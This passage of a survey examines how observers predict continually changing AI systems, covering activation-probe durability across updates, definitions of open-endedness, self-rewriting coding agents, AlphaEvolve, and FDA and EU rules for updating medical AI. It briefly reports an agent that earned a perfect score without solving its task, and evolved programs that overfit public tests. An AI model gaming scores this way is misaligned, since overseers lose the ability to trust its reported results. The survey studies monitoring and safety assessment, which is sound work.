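| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31°) | 0.926 (17°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (31°) | 0.938 (17°) |

The probes ranked requests about as well as before, despite large rotations. A probe measures activity along only one direction, so changes at right angles to it don't affect its score. The point at which a probe flags a request was less stable. In a second set of requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% on the base models and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models.

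Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often made probes unreliable, while storing the weights at lower precision mostly did not. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes for whether a model would refuse or comply were comparatively stable. Tsatsos's results were more encouraging, perhaps because Tsatsos tested only one kind of probe. Duan could repair the unreliable probes without new labelled examples by realigning the new model's activity with the old model's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05, and none of the probes in the table has a drop nearly that large. The paper's own probes describe each request by its distances from a fixed set of example requests. These distances stay the same if training rotates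 all the activations together.

Some probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, which makes them a kind of observer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one probe trained on a checkpoint from step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while a probe of another design fell from 0.67 to 0.56. In terms of two-time loss, what the first probe learned from the earlier checkpoint remained useful on the later one. But it needs the later checkpoint's activations as input, so it can't predict anything about that checkpoint before it exists.

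A model can change how it uses information even while a probe for that information keeps working. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether six base models and their chat versions could tell German texts written by people from those written by AI. Probes separated the two kinds well. The models' own answers did not, and further training made those answers worse on average. But further training repaired several models' answers about whether negated statements were true. An observer who checked only the probes would have missed both changes.

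### Whether these explanations help people predict the changed model

None of these studies tested whether explanations helped people predict a changed model better. They measured whether scores matched a full calculation, whether features affected outputs and whether probes kept their accuracy. Fumagalli and colleagues call experiments with people "paramount", and Muschalik and colleagues ask for a rigorous evaluation of how people use explanations that keep changing. Even for fixed models, explanations have often improved people's predictions only slightly, so we can't assume that continually updated explanations would do more.

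The simulation test could be adapted for this purpose. Nurses who had learned how the March model behaves would predict the September model's answers. Some would get no explanation, others an explanation of the September model, and others a list of what had changed since March. The researchers should separately score the predictions for patients whose answers had changed. If only 5 answers in 100 had changed, a nurse who knew the March model perfectly would already get 95 right, and a perfect account of the change could add only 5 more.

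## Open-ended learning: what observers can predict and what they can learn from it

An online learner changes because its data change. An open-ended learner also creates some of its own tasks or designs, so it can keep surprising an observer even if nothing around it changes. For example, a triage model that invents practice cases might spend one month on variants of chest pain and the next on a kind of patient no nurse at the hospital has seen. Researchers who build such systems want these surprises, but they need a way to distinguish them from noise.

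### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) proposes defining open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs, programs or game-playing policies. An observer who has seen the artefacts up to time t predicts the one at a later time T, with loss ℓ(t,T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

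**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].

**Learnability:** for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

E is the average over any randomness in the artefacts. Novelty means that if the observer stops watching today, then for every future artefact there is a later one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the longer the observer watches, the better they can predict any given future artefact.

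Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads the papers of another research lab. The student finds the work novel if later papers keep getting harder to predict, as quantum mechanics would be for someone who knows only Newtonian physics. The work is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the next one. The student decides what to predict, and will probably care about a paper's method but not its font. In the definition, the loss function represents this choice. The observer must fix the loss function before knowing anything about the system, since otherwise they could ignore the system's artefacts and judge some of their own.

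The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student. A mouse could never learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them.

Whether a system is open-ended can also depend on how long the observer watches. Someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles may keep finding surprises that earlier articles help to explain. But once their memory is full, they start to forget what they read, and a longer history no longer helps. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions only up to some time horizon.

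### Why two noisy televisions fail

Suppose a television shows a random number between 0 and 1 every second. A new viewer may guess badly at first, but soon learns that the best guess is always 0.5, with an average squared error of 1/12. The viewer can't predict the numbers, but the error is the same for the next number as for one a year away. The television therefore fails the novelty condition, because later numbers are no harder to predict than earlier ones.

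Now suppose that someone keeps switching the television to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary pattern of noise. Every switch can surprise the viewer, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one, so the television fails the learnability condition. If the patterns were not arbitrary, and the remote control instead picked channels from a fixed list with fixed probabilities, a viewer could eventually learn the list, and the switched television would be no more novel than the first one.

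### A random walk passes

The definition does not exclude all noise. Consider a point that moves along a line by a random step every second, where the steps are independent and have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The observer predicts the point's position. The best forecast is that it will stay where it was last seen, and because the variances of independent steps add up, the expected squared error is

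E[ℓ(t,T)] = T − t

| The observer has watched until | Error for T = 10 | Error for T = 20 | Error for T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| t = 5 | 5 | 15 | 95 |
| t = 9 | 1 | 11 | 91 |

The error increases along each row, which satisfies novelty, and decreases down each column, which satisfies learnability. The random walk is therefore open-ended by the definition for as long as it runs. But an observer who knows the rule at the start has nothing more to learn about how the point moves, and their forecasts improve only because they have more recent information.

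Hughes and colleagues do not discuss random walks, though they say that averaging removes the effect of pure chance. That works for the first television, where chance adds the same amount to every error, but in a random walk chance adds more to the error the further ahead the observer predicts.

In an appendix, they suggest subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable error from the loss. Whether this excludes the random walk depends on what counts as unavoidable. An observer who knows the rule and has seen the same history can't get the loss below T − t, so subtracting that amount leaves 0 everywhere and excludes the walk. Subtracting only the randomness of the final step leaves T − t − 1, which doesn't exclude it.

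In another appendix's version of learnability, watching for longer must be unlikely to make a prediction worse. This version does exclude the random walk if "unlikely" means, for example, less than 5% of the time. With normally distributed steps, watching for one more second makes the forecast of a given later position worse between 35% and 50% of the time, because the latest step often leads away from where the point will end up. But this stricter test might also exclude a noisy system that an observer could learn from. The appendices also restate the definition in terms of how briefly an observer can describe each artefact. The random walk passes that version, because describing a position to a fixed precision takes more information the longer ago the observer last saw the point.

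The best defence of the definition is that the loss represents what the observer finds interesting. Someone who chooses the squared error in position has decided that the position is worth knowing. If the observer instead predicted each step, the expected error would always be 1, and the same walk would not meet the novelty requirement. The definition is therefore consistent, but whether a system counts as open-ended depends mostly on the choice of loss. It would also be useful to compare a long-time observer with a newcomer who knows the rules and has seen only the latest artefact. In a random walk both predict equally well, whereas a student who has read all of a lab's papers should predict the next one better than a student who has read only the last.

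### POET, AdA and AlphaGo

Hughes and colleagues give three main examples of open-ended systems. They argue from how each system works and do not measure any observer's loss.

POET trains a population of simulated agents, each paired with a terrain. It makes small random changes to the terrains, favours those that separate good agents from bad ones, and periodically moves agents from one terrain to another. Agents eventually cross terrains that they could not learn to cross by training on them directly, because skills from one terrain help on another. According to Hughes and colleagues, the terrains are novel because the changes are random, and learnable because each change is small, so a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to its present features. A random walk with small steps would be learnable for the same reason, but POET also selects terrains by how the agents perform on them, so an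 observer who has studied the agents should have an advantage over someone who has seen only the latest terrain. POET will stop being novel once its agents can cross every terrain it can generate.

**AdA** is an agent that learns in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its training favours the tasks it can currently learn the most from. The artefacts are copies of the agent saved during training, and the observer tries to predict what each copy can do. AdA gradually learns to handle more and harder tasks that it did not train on, and the order of its training tasks helps a person follow its progress. But novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, because the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network are both limited. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about a month. They expect that with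 ten times as much computing, AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended.

AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, learned largely by playing against itself, and its artefacts are the successive policies it produced. Expert players found some of its winning moves very unlikely. Hughes and colleagues argue that people could learn from its games and that further training still produced policies that beat them. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in these policies. An average player would find them novel early on, but at some point they would become too strange to learn from.

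Hughes and colleagues argued that the foundation models of 2024, the large general models behind chatbots, were not open-ended. Such a model learns from a fixed dataset. Since the model could learn the data, an observer who could learn them too would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. A chatbot may still seem endlessly new to a person, who can't remember all the data it was trained on.

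They acknowledged that the dataset isn't really fixed, because developers retrain models on new data, some of which comes from people using earlier models. They also noted that a model's output depends on the text it receives, and that a system could in principle use this to combine ideas without end if something outside the model checked which combinations were valid. Several systems have since used a frozen language model in this way.

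### Choosing what is worth learning

An open-ended system also has to choose among endless possible tasks. A common method is to prefer tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. This avoids tasks that are too hard or already mastered, but Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that an agent could still spend forever rearranging cutlery into slightly new patterns. Formulas that measure novelty have a similar weakness, because a system can score well on them by producing trivial variations.

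OMNI instead uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which people describe what interests or bores them. If the model classifies a task as boring, OMNI multiplies the task's chance of selection by 0.001.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple game of gathering materials and making tools. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were improving equally on all 105 interesting and boring tasks, a method based on progress alone would choose boring ones 86% of the time. OMNI, with a perfect judge of interest, would choose them about 0.6% of the time. In Crafter and two other simulated worlds, OMNI's agents learned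 more than agents that chose tasks at random or by progress alone.

In the Crafter test, a language model largely recovered a distinction that the researchers had drawn themselves. This is weaker evidence that the model could identify a valuable task that nobody had thought of. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, OMNI's language model is a proxy observer, a part of the system that stands in for the people outside it. The system will follow the proxy's judgements even when they differ from those people's.

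Some researchers use a learning agent as the observer instead of a human. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) train an agent to cooperate with partners it has never met, in games such as the cooking game Overcooked. ROTATE keeps generating capable partners with whom the agent still performs poorly, then trains the agent to work with them. Wang and colleagues call this open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, with the partners as artefacts and the agent as observer. We cannot tell from the agent's progress whether a person could follow what the agent or its partners are learning.

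### Agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves its own program. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

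It starts with one coding agent, a frozen language model with a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It edits a copy of its own program to make the change.
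4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools, several attempts at each task, and a step in which a language model picked the best attempt. These changes also helped with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

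An agent's score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. An observer who judged each agent by its score would have abandoned that line. A version of the system that kept only its latest agent also did worse overall. Knowing which improvement an agent was about to attempt wasn't enough to predict the result, because different ways of building the same editing tool led to very different scores. In a separate experiment on another problem, one agent earned a perfect score without solving it.

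People can trace how an agent came about because the archive records every change and its author. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured only how well the agents programmed. They did not test whether anyone could predict the next agent, so their results do not establish that the system is open-ended for a human observer. A run took about two weeks, and nobody knows whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer one.

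*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants, because a weak agent can have strong offspring. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem, so its program may be different at the end of a task than at the start.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure for choosing what kind of improvement an agent should look for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs tasks and another edits the whole program, including its own code. The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks unrelated to improving code, which were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing a reward for a simulated four-legged robot.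 The table gives median scores over five runs, on test tasks that were not used during the improvement process.

| | First agent | Original Darwin Gödel Machine | Version adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting acceptance | 0 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Robot reward | 0.060 | 0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored 0 for papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. On programming, hyperagents improved about as much as the original system did, and their score on the full Polyglot test rose from 0.084 to 0.267.

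Without being told to, hyperagents wrote code to track their performance over time and built a memory of what had worked. In one run, the system wrote in its notes that a change to the paper reviewer had gone too far, because the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The system then described a correction and set a target of 62 to 64% accuracy. An observer can therefore read why the system made a change and what effect it predicted, but can't tell from the notes how reliable such predictions are.

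The skill of improving also carried over to a new subject. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots and had them build programs to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the best program's score rose from 0 to 0.630. With the original editing part, the best score stayed at 0. Moving only the evolved editing part to the new subject gave 0.620, while moving only the part that performs tasks gave 0.100. An observer who had studied the agents' work on papers and robots, but not how they edited themselves, would have missed the source of most of the gain in the new subject.

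In the main experiments, hyperagents could not change the language model, the tasks, the tests or the rule for choosing parents, so the system did not reach Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' grade of total self-modification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. After 200 rounds of improvement on the grading task, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

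### Programs that evolve other programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve a program that a person supplies, but it does not rewrite itself (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The person also provides a second program that scores any solution. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and gives them to a language model with their scores. The model proposes changes, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores the new program and stores it for later rounds.

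AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous record for this case, 49, came from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%. Novikov and colleagues found it surprisingly effective to evolve a program that searches for a solution instead of evolving the solution directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mainly used AlphaEvolve in this way. An observer then has to predict both which search program will emerge and what it will find.

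The scoring program makes the results easier to trust than to predict. For example, anyone can check the 48 multiplications with algebra, even though hardly anyone could have predicted them. However, the system works only on problems that a program can score. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*), so many of the people who now set its goals and read the evolved programs are outside the laboratory that built it.

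It is less clear how much of what such systems produce is new. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems, each lasting 100 rounds, on 16 problems in mathematics and programming. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. An observer who had kept the deleted lines could have recognized much of the later code.

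The most common change was adjusting a number in the program. Changes to a program's basic structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. To see how much the later rounds of the mathematics runs contributed, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and used a standard method to tune only their numbers, with 24 tests each. For 13 of the 15 programs they compared with the end of the run, tuning did at least as well as all the remaining rounds. Much of the late progress on these problems was therefore ordinary tuning, and the runs may have stopped producing new ideas well before the scores stopped rising.

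Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether a breakthrough would happen again. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score in their run, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original score. They conclude that the gain in score is broadly repeatable even though the program is not. However, the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the gain, so a program at that level might be no better than the one the breakthrough started from. Still, it seems clear that an observer has a better chance of predicting the next program's approximate score than its code.

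Even the score can be misleading. In the programming contests, the systems used public tests to improve their programs, which Pelleriti and colleagues later scored on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, one system gained about 1,600 rating points on the private tests, while another lost about as many even though its public score had risen.

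### A limit on prediction in principle

These systems are hard to predict partly because they are large and use randomness, but a mathematical result suggests that some unpredictability would remain without either. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2018), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil proved that a certain strong form of open-ended evolution must be undecidable. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The classic example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop.

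The proof assumes that the system follows a computable rule, so a computer with enough time could work out its state at any moment. It also assumes that the system runs forever, with no limit on memory, and that at some moments it is adapted to its environment, which roughly means that its state contains nearly all the information needed to describe that environment. Strong open-endedness requires the complexity of these adapted states to keep growing in a stable way. The measures of complexity count structure and give random noise a low value, which avoids one of the problems with the noisy television.

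If the measured complexity of a system's adapted states grows stably, no algorithm can identify every moment at which the system is adapted. If one could, a fixed program and a number would be enough to describe any adapted state, with the number 1,000 giving the thousandth. All the structure would be in the fixed program, so the measured complexity would keep falling back below a fixed limit and could not grow stably.

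The theorem rules out only a general method for identifying all future adapted states, so an observer may still be able to predict the next artefact. An observer can find the state after a thousand steps by running the system that long, and may be able to forecast a score without doing so. The theorem also shows that undecidability is necessary for this kind of open-endedness, but not that it is sufficient. Real systems have limited memory and running time, and AdA levelled off within about a month, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. It matters most to anyone who wants a complete forecast of a system meant to grow more complex forever.

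### What people have learned from Go and chess programs

Learnability is easier to study in Go and chess, which people have played and kept records of for centuries. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It uses a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice.

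In one study, the quality of professional Go players' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good play. This suggests that the programs helped players break with habit as well as avoid errors. But a move memorised from a program would also count as new if no professional had played it before, so the study can't fully separate understanding from copying. The study also used a Go program to rate the moves, and its ratings may be biased towards the style that players learned from such programs.

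This study, by Shin, Kim and colleagues, measured the quality of moves in games between people. It shows that people learned something useful from superhuman programs. Hughes and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can raise their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from its play, but it didn't measure win rates against AlphaGo. It also doesn't show that a player who had studied one version of AlphaGo could better predict the next, which the definition requires.

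In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to directly teach people strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that taught itself chess. They searched its internal activity for directions that corresponded to such concepts, and kept a concept only if it was both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in other positions. It was new if it described AlphaZero's games better than it described games between people.

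Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts. They first worked without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to a set of puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often at the end than at the start. This resembles a simulation test, because players have to say what the program would do in positions they haven't seen. It is unusually direct evidence that people can learn to predict a superhuman system. However, only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. They were also among the best players in the world, so the result is weak evidence of what a club player could learn.

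In both studies, people learned from programs that had finished training or that changed independently of the people learning from them. The grandmasters studied one frozen version of AlphaZero at their own pace. If it had kept training, what they learned might have gone out of date, as a nurse's knowledge of a triage model does when the model keeps learning in use.

A program that teaches experts a great deal can still have weaknesses that its best play does not reveal. Hughes and colleagues cite 2023 work in which researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat strong Go programs modeled on AlphaZero. The opponent found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn and win with. Self-play had given professionals new ideas for years without exploring that part of the game, and someone who had studied only the programs' successes would have had little reason to look there.

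## Judging the safety of a system that can still change

If a hospital tests its triage model before using it, the test result applies to real patients only while the model remains unchanged. A frozen model without memory remains unchanged for as long as the hospital keeps it, but a model that learns in use does so only until its next update.

This is why Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn against late changes. Their example is the team of bots OpenAI entered in a 2018 tournament of the video game Dota 2. Even a small change can matter, as GPT-4o's fine-tuning on insecure code showed.

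### What it costs to test every version

Suppose the hospital will use the model only if it makes a dangerous error, such as sending home someone who needs intensive care, with fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs enough tests that a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

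0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 tests without a failure. If the developer releases a new version every week, a hospital that tests each one from scratch needs 52 × 2,995 = 155,740 tests a year. A hospital that sees 200 patients a day would take 15 days to collect 2,995 new cases, and by then the developer would have released two newer versions.

Testing on old records is quicker, because the model can process thousands of them in minutes. But if the hospital uses the same records every week and the developer sees the results, later versions may pass only because they suit those records. Even with fresh records, a year of testing will produce some wrong verdicts. Two or three of the 52 versions would pass by luck if every version had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and 13 or 14 would fail even if every version were ten times safer than required.

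A model like Cursor's Composer, which could change every five hours, would need more than 5 million tests a year. A company with as many users as Cursor could probably run them. Deciding whether each output was harmful would be harder, since this may take an expert some time for a long programming task.

The hospital can save work by reusing evidence from the old version to assess the new one. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the share of cases on which only the new version fails. Suppose the two versions give different answers for 2% of patients. To be 95% confident that new failures affect fewer than 1 patient in 2,000, the hospital must find none in 5,990 cases, but its doctors have to judge only the 120 or so on which the versions disagree. This works for a model that answers "bed" or "home", but is much less useful for a chatbot, whose wording may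 change in nearly every reply.

Each update also raises the hospital's upper limit on the failure rate by 1 in 2,000. After ten updates the limit has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, and the hospital can no longer be 95% confident that the true rate is below it. Eventually the hospital has to test the current version from scratch.

### Five ways to deal with later changes

Regulators and engineers have several alternatives to testing every version in full.

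| Response | What it assumes | What it loses | What someone has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Patients and treatments stay much the same | Adaptation to drift | How long the test results will stay valid |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | The developer knows which changes are coming | Improvements that nobody planned | Which measurements would reveal a harmful change |
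| Retest when a trigger is met | The trigger comes before serious harm | Protection between triggers | Which signs come before harm |
| Monitor and roll back | People notice failures and can undo them | Whatever goes wrong before anyone notices | How much harm can happen in that time |
| Keep a safety case under revision | Someone keeps checking the reasons for thinking the system safe | Quick, cheap updates | Which changes would undermine those reasons |

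All of these depend on limits, such as a maximum error rate or a maximum delay before someone intervenes, and none requires anyone to predict the model's answer for a particular patient. Limits are easier to predict than answers, but someone still has to choose the right quantity to limit.

The simplest response is to freeze the model, but the fixed model at the Perth hospital became much less accurate at forecasting bed numbers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that banning learning outside the laboratory would make many applications of AI impossible. They cite personal assistants as an example of systems that adapt in this way, continually learning from what their users do.

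As a compromise, they also mention that some adaptive systems may need a limited life, after which engineers reset them or erase what the systems have stored. The hospital could let its model learn for a month and then return it to the tested version. Resetting limits how long a bad change can last, but not how severe it can be. A reset every 50 rounds might have prevented the sudden collapse of the simulated customer-service agent, but nobody would have known beforehand to choose 50.

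### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The maker can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan, and if the FDA accepts it, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the FDA had accepted such plans for some time before a 2022 law explicitly authorised it to do so. The version of the guidance for AI devices on the FDA's website, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

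FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a public briefing, explains the three parts of a plan:

- **Description of modifications.** This lists each planned change, and says whether it will happen automatically or by hand, and on every device or only at some sites.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
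- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The FDA's worked example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor is looking. The maker's plan allows retraining to make the system faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves alone) stay above a set level. Retraining makes the system 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original, so the maker can release the new version without applying again. The maker then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't mention this change, which could significantly affect safety, so the maker has to submit a new application.

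The protocol in this example requires a test before release, so the maker doesn't have to predict which lesions the retrained system will highlight, or even that its accuracy will hold up. But the maker does have to know which measures matter. The update that made Marvin's teammates perform worse, for example, would have passed any test of average accuracy. The FDA's advice on labels could help with this problem, because it recommends that makers tell users about each change and the device's current performance, for instance through a version history. OpenAI's users had no such warning about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

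The plans also guard against slow decline. If a maker compared each version only with the one before, ten losses, each too small to detect, could add up to a large one. The impact assessment therefore has to compare every modified version with the unmodified device. Similarly, when another company seeks clearance for a device because it resembles one already on the market, it must compare its device with the older one as it was before any changes under the older device's plan.

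The FDA says its guidance also covers devices that learn continuously. It suggests clear limits on how far automatic updates can go, and it urges makers to discuss plans for such updates with the agency before they apply. It also recommends that any plan contain only a few specific changes that the maker can verify. Such a plan suits a model that updates every month but not one that updates after every patient, because nobody can run thousands of tests between one patient and the next.

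Boundaries can still work for a continuous learner if the part that changes is simple enough. Suppose the triage model's weights are frozen, and learning can move only the threshold score above which it recommends a bed, and only between 0.3 and 0.5. Raising this threshold can only turn "bed" into "home". So if the hospital tests the model at 0.5 and finds that it wrongly sends home acceptably few patients, every lower setting is at least as safe in that respect. A test at 0.3 shows the largest number of unnecessary beds. These two tests cover every version the model could become, at least while the patients stay similar. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make the same point about an intelligent thermostat, whose settings relate clearly to what it does. A network with billions of changing weights has no such end points to test.

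Other regulators are adopting the approach. The US, British and Canadian regulators have said that change control plans should be bounded, risk-based and transparent, according to AgencyIQ's *MHRA, FDA and Health Canada offer “guiding principles”*. In August 2026 an international group of regulators, the IMDRF, finalised common principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

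### Changes that nobody plans

A change control plan works only for changes the maker knows about. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three ways in which a device built on generative AI can change. The maker may update it, its model may keep evolving, or another company may update the foundation model it is built on. In the last case, a medical chatbot could start to behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing.

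These problems come from a discussion paper the FDA published in August 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is meant only to gather comments, which were due by 19 October, and does not change any policy. One of the paper's questions is how makers would detect an update to a foundation model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

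*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains why existing rules fit generative AI medical devices badly. The rules require a new check after release when the design changes, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. The FDA is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat a standard set of tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that makers would compare a modified device's results with those from before release, possibly under a change control plan.

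The paper bases its approach to judging safety on how doctors qualify, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The comparison is useful but limited, because a model's skills can change overnight and a doctor's seldom do. A yearly re-examination would therefore mean much less for a model.

Lenz, who advises device companies, doubts that the FDA will accept the trade. An earlier guidance document already allowed evidence collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it. Her more basic objection is that the paper doesn't explain how to set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary and which may be under continuous adjustment. Makers have to set these marks before they test, and without them there is no limit to enforce before or after release.

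Someone also has to decide what should trigger a new test. The FDA asked for suggestions in September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. Retesting whenever the weights change would miss changes in the patient population. Retesting when measured accuracy falls would cover both, but only after some patients have received worse answers. Sheng and Lu's search for warning signs of lost answers suggests that no single signal will suit every task.

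How well monitoring works depends on how fast failures become visible. At the hospital with 200 patients a day, a dangerous error with 1 patient in 1,000 means about 1.4 errors a week. If an update raises the rate to 1 in 100, the hospital will see about 14 in the next week and can hardly miss the change. If the rate only doubles, the hospital should expect 12 errors in the next 30 days instead of 6. An alarm set at 11 errors would go off by chance in about 4% of normal months and would catch the doubling only about two times in three. By the end of that month, a model that updates weekly would have changed four times.

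Several hospitals could find out sooner by pooling their results, but only if they all used the same version of the model. When each hospital's model learns from its own patients, the versions differ.

Rollback also works only if an earlier version is available and people can undo the harm. OpenAI had an earlier version when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but restoring it could not undo decisions that people had made on the model's advice. An old version may also no longer suit current conditions, as when the hospital returns to a model that was never trained on cases of a new disease.

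### European law and aviation rules

The European Union's 2024 AI Act directly addresses systems that continue to learn. It sets requirements for high-risk uses of AI, which include emergency patient triage. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

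A change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that go on learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A triage model could therefore go on learning within the described range without a new assessment each time. This is close to the American approach and has the same weakness. The model will soon leave a range that is too narrow, but if the range is too broad, the first assessment is of little use in judging what the model may become.

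The Act also requires providers of such systems to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operation. The triage model whose forecasts lead doctors to admit more patients has such a loop. A test on stored records can't reveal this risk, because records from before the model's release don't contain people's reactions to it.

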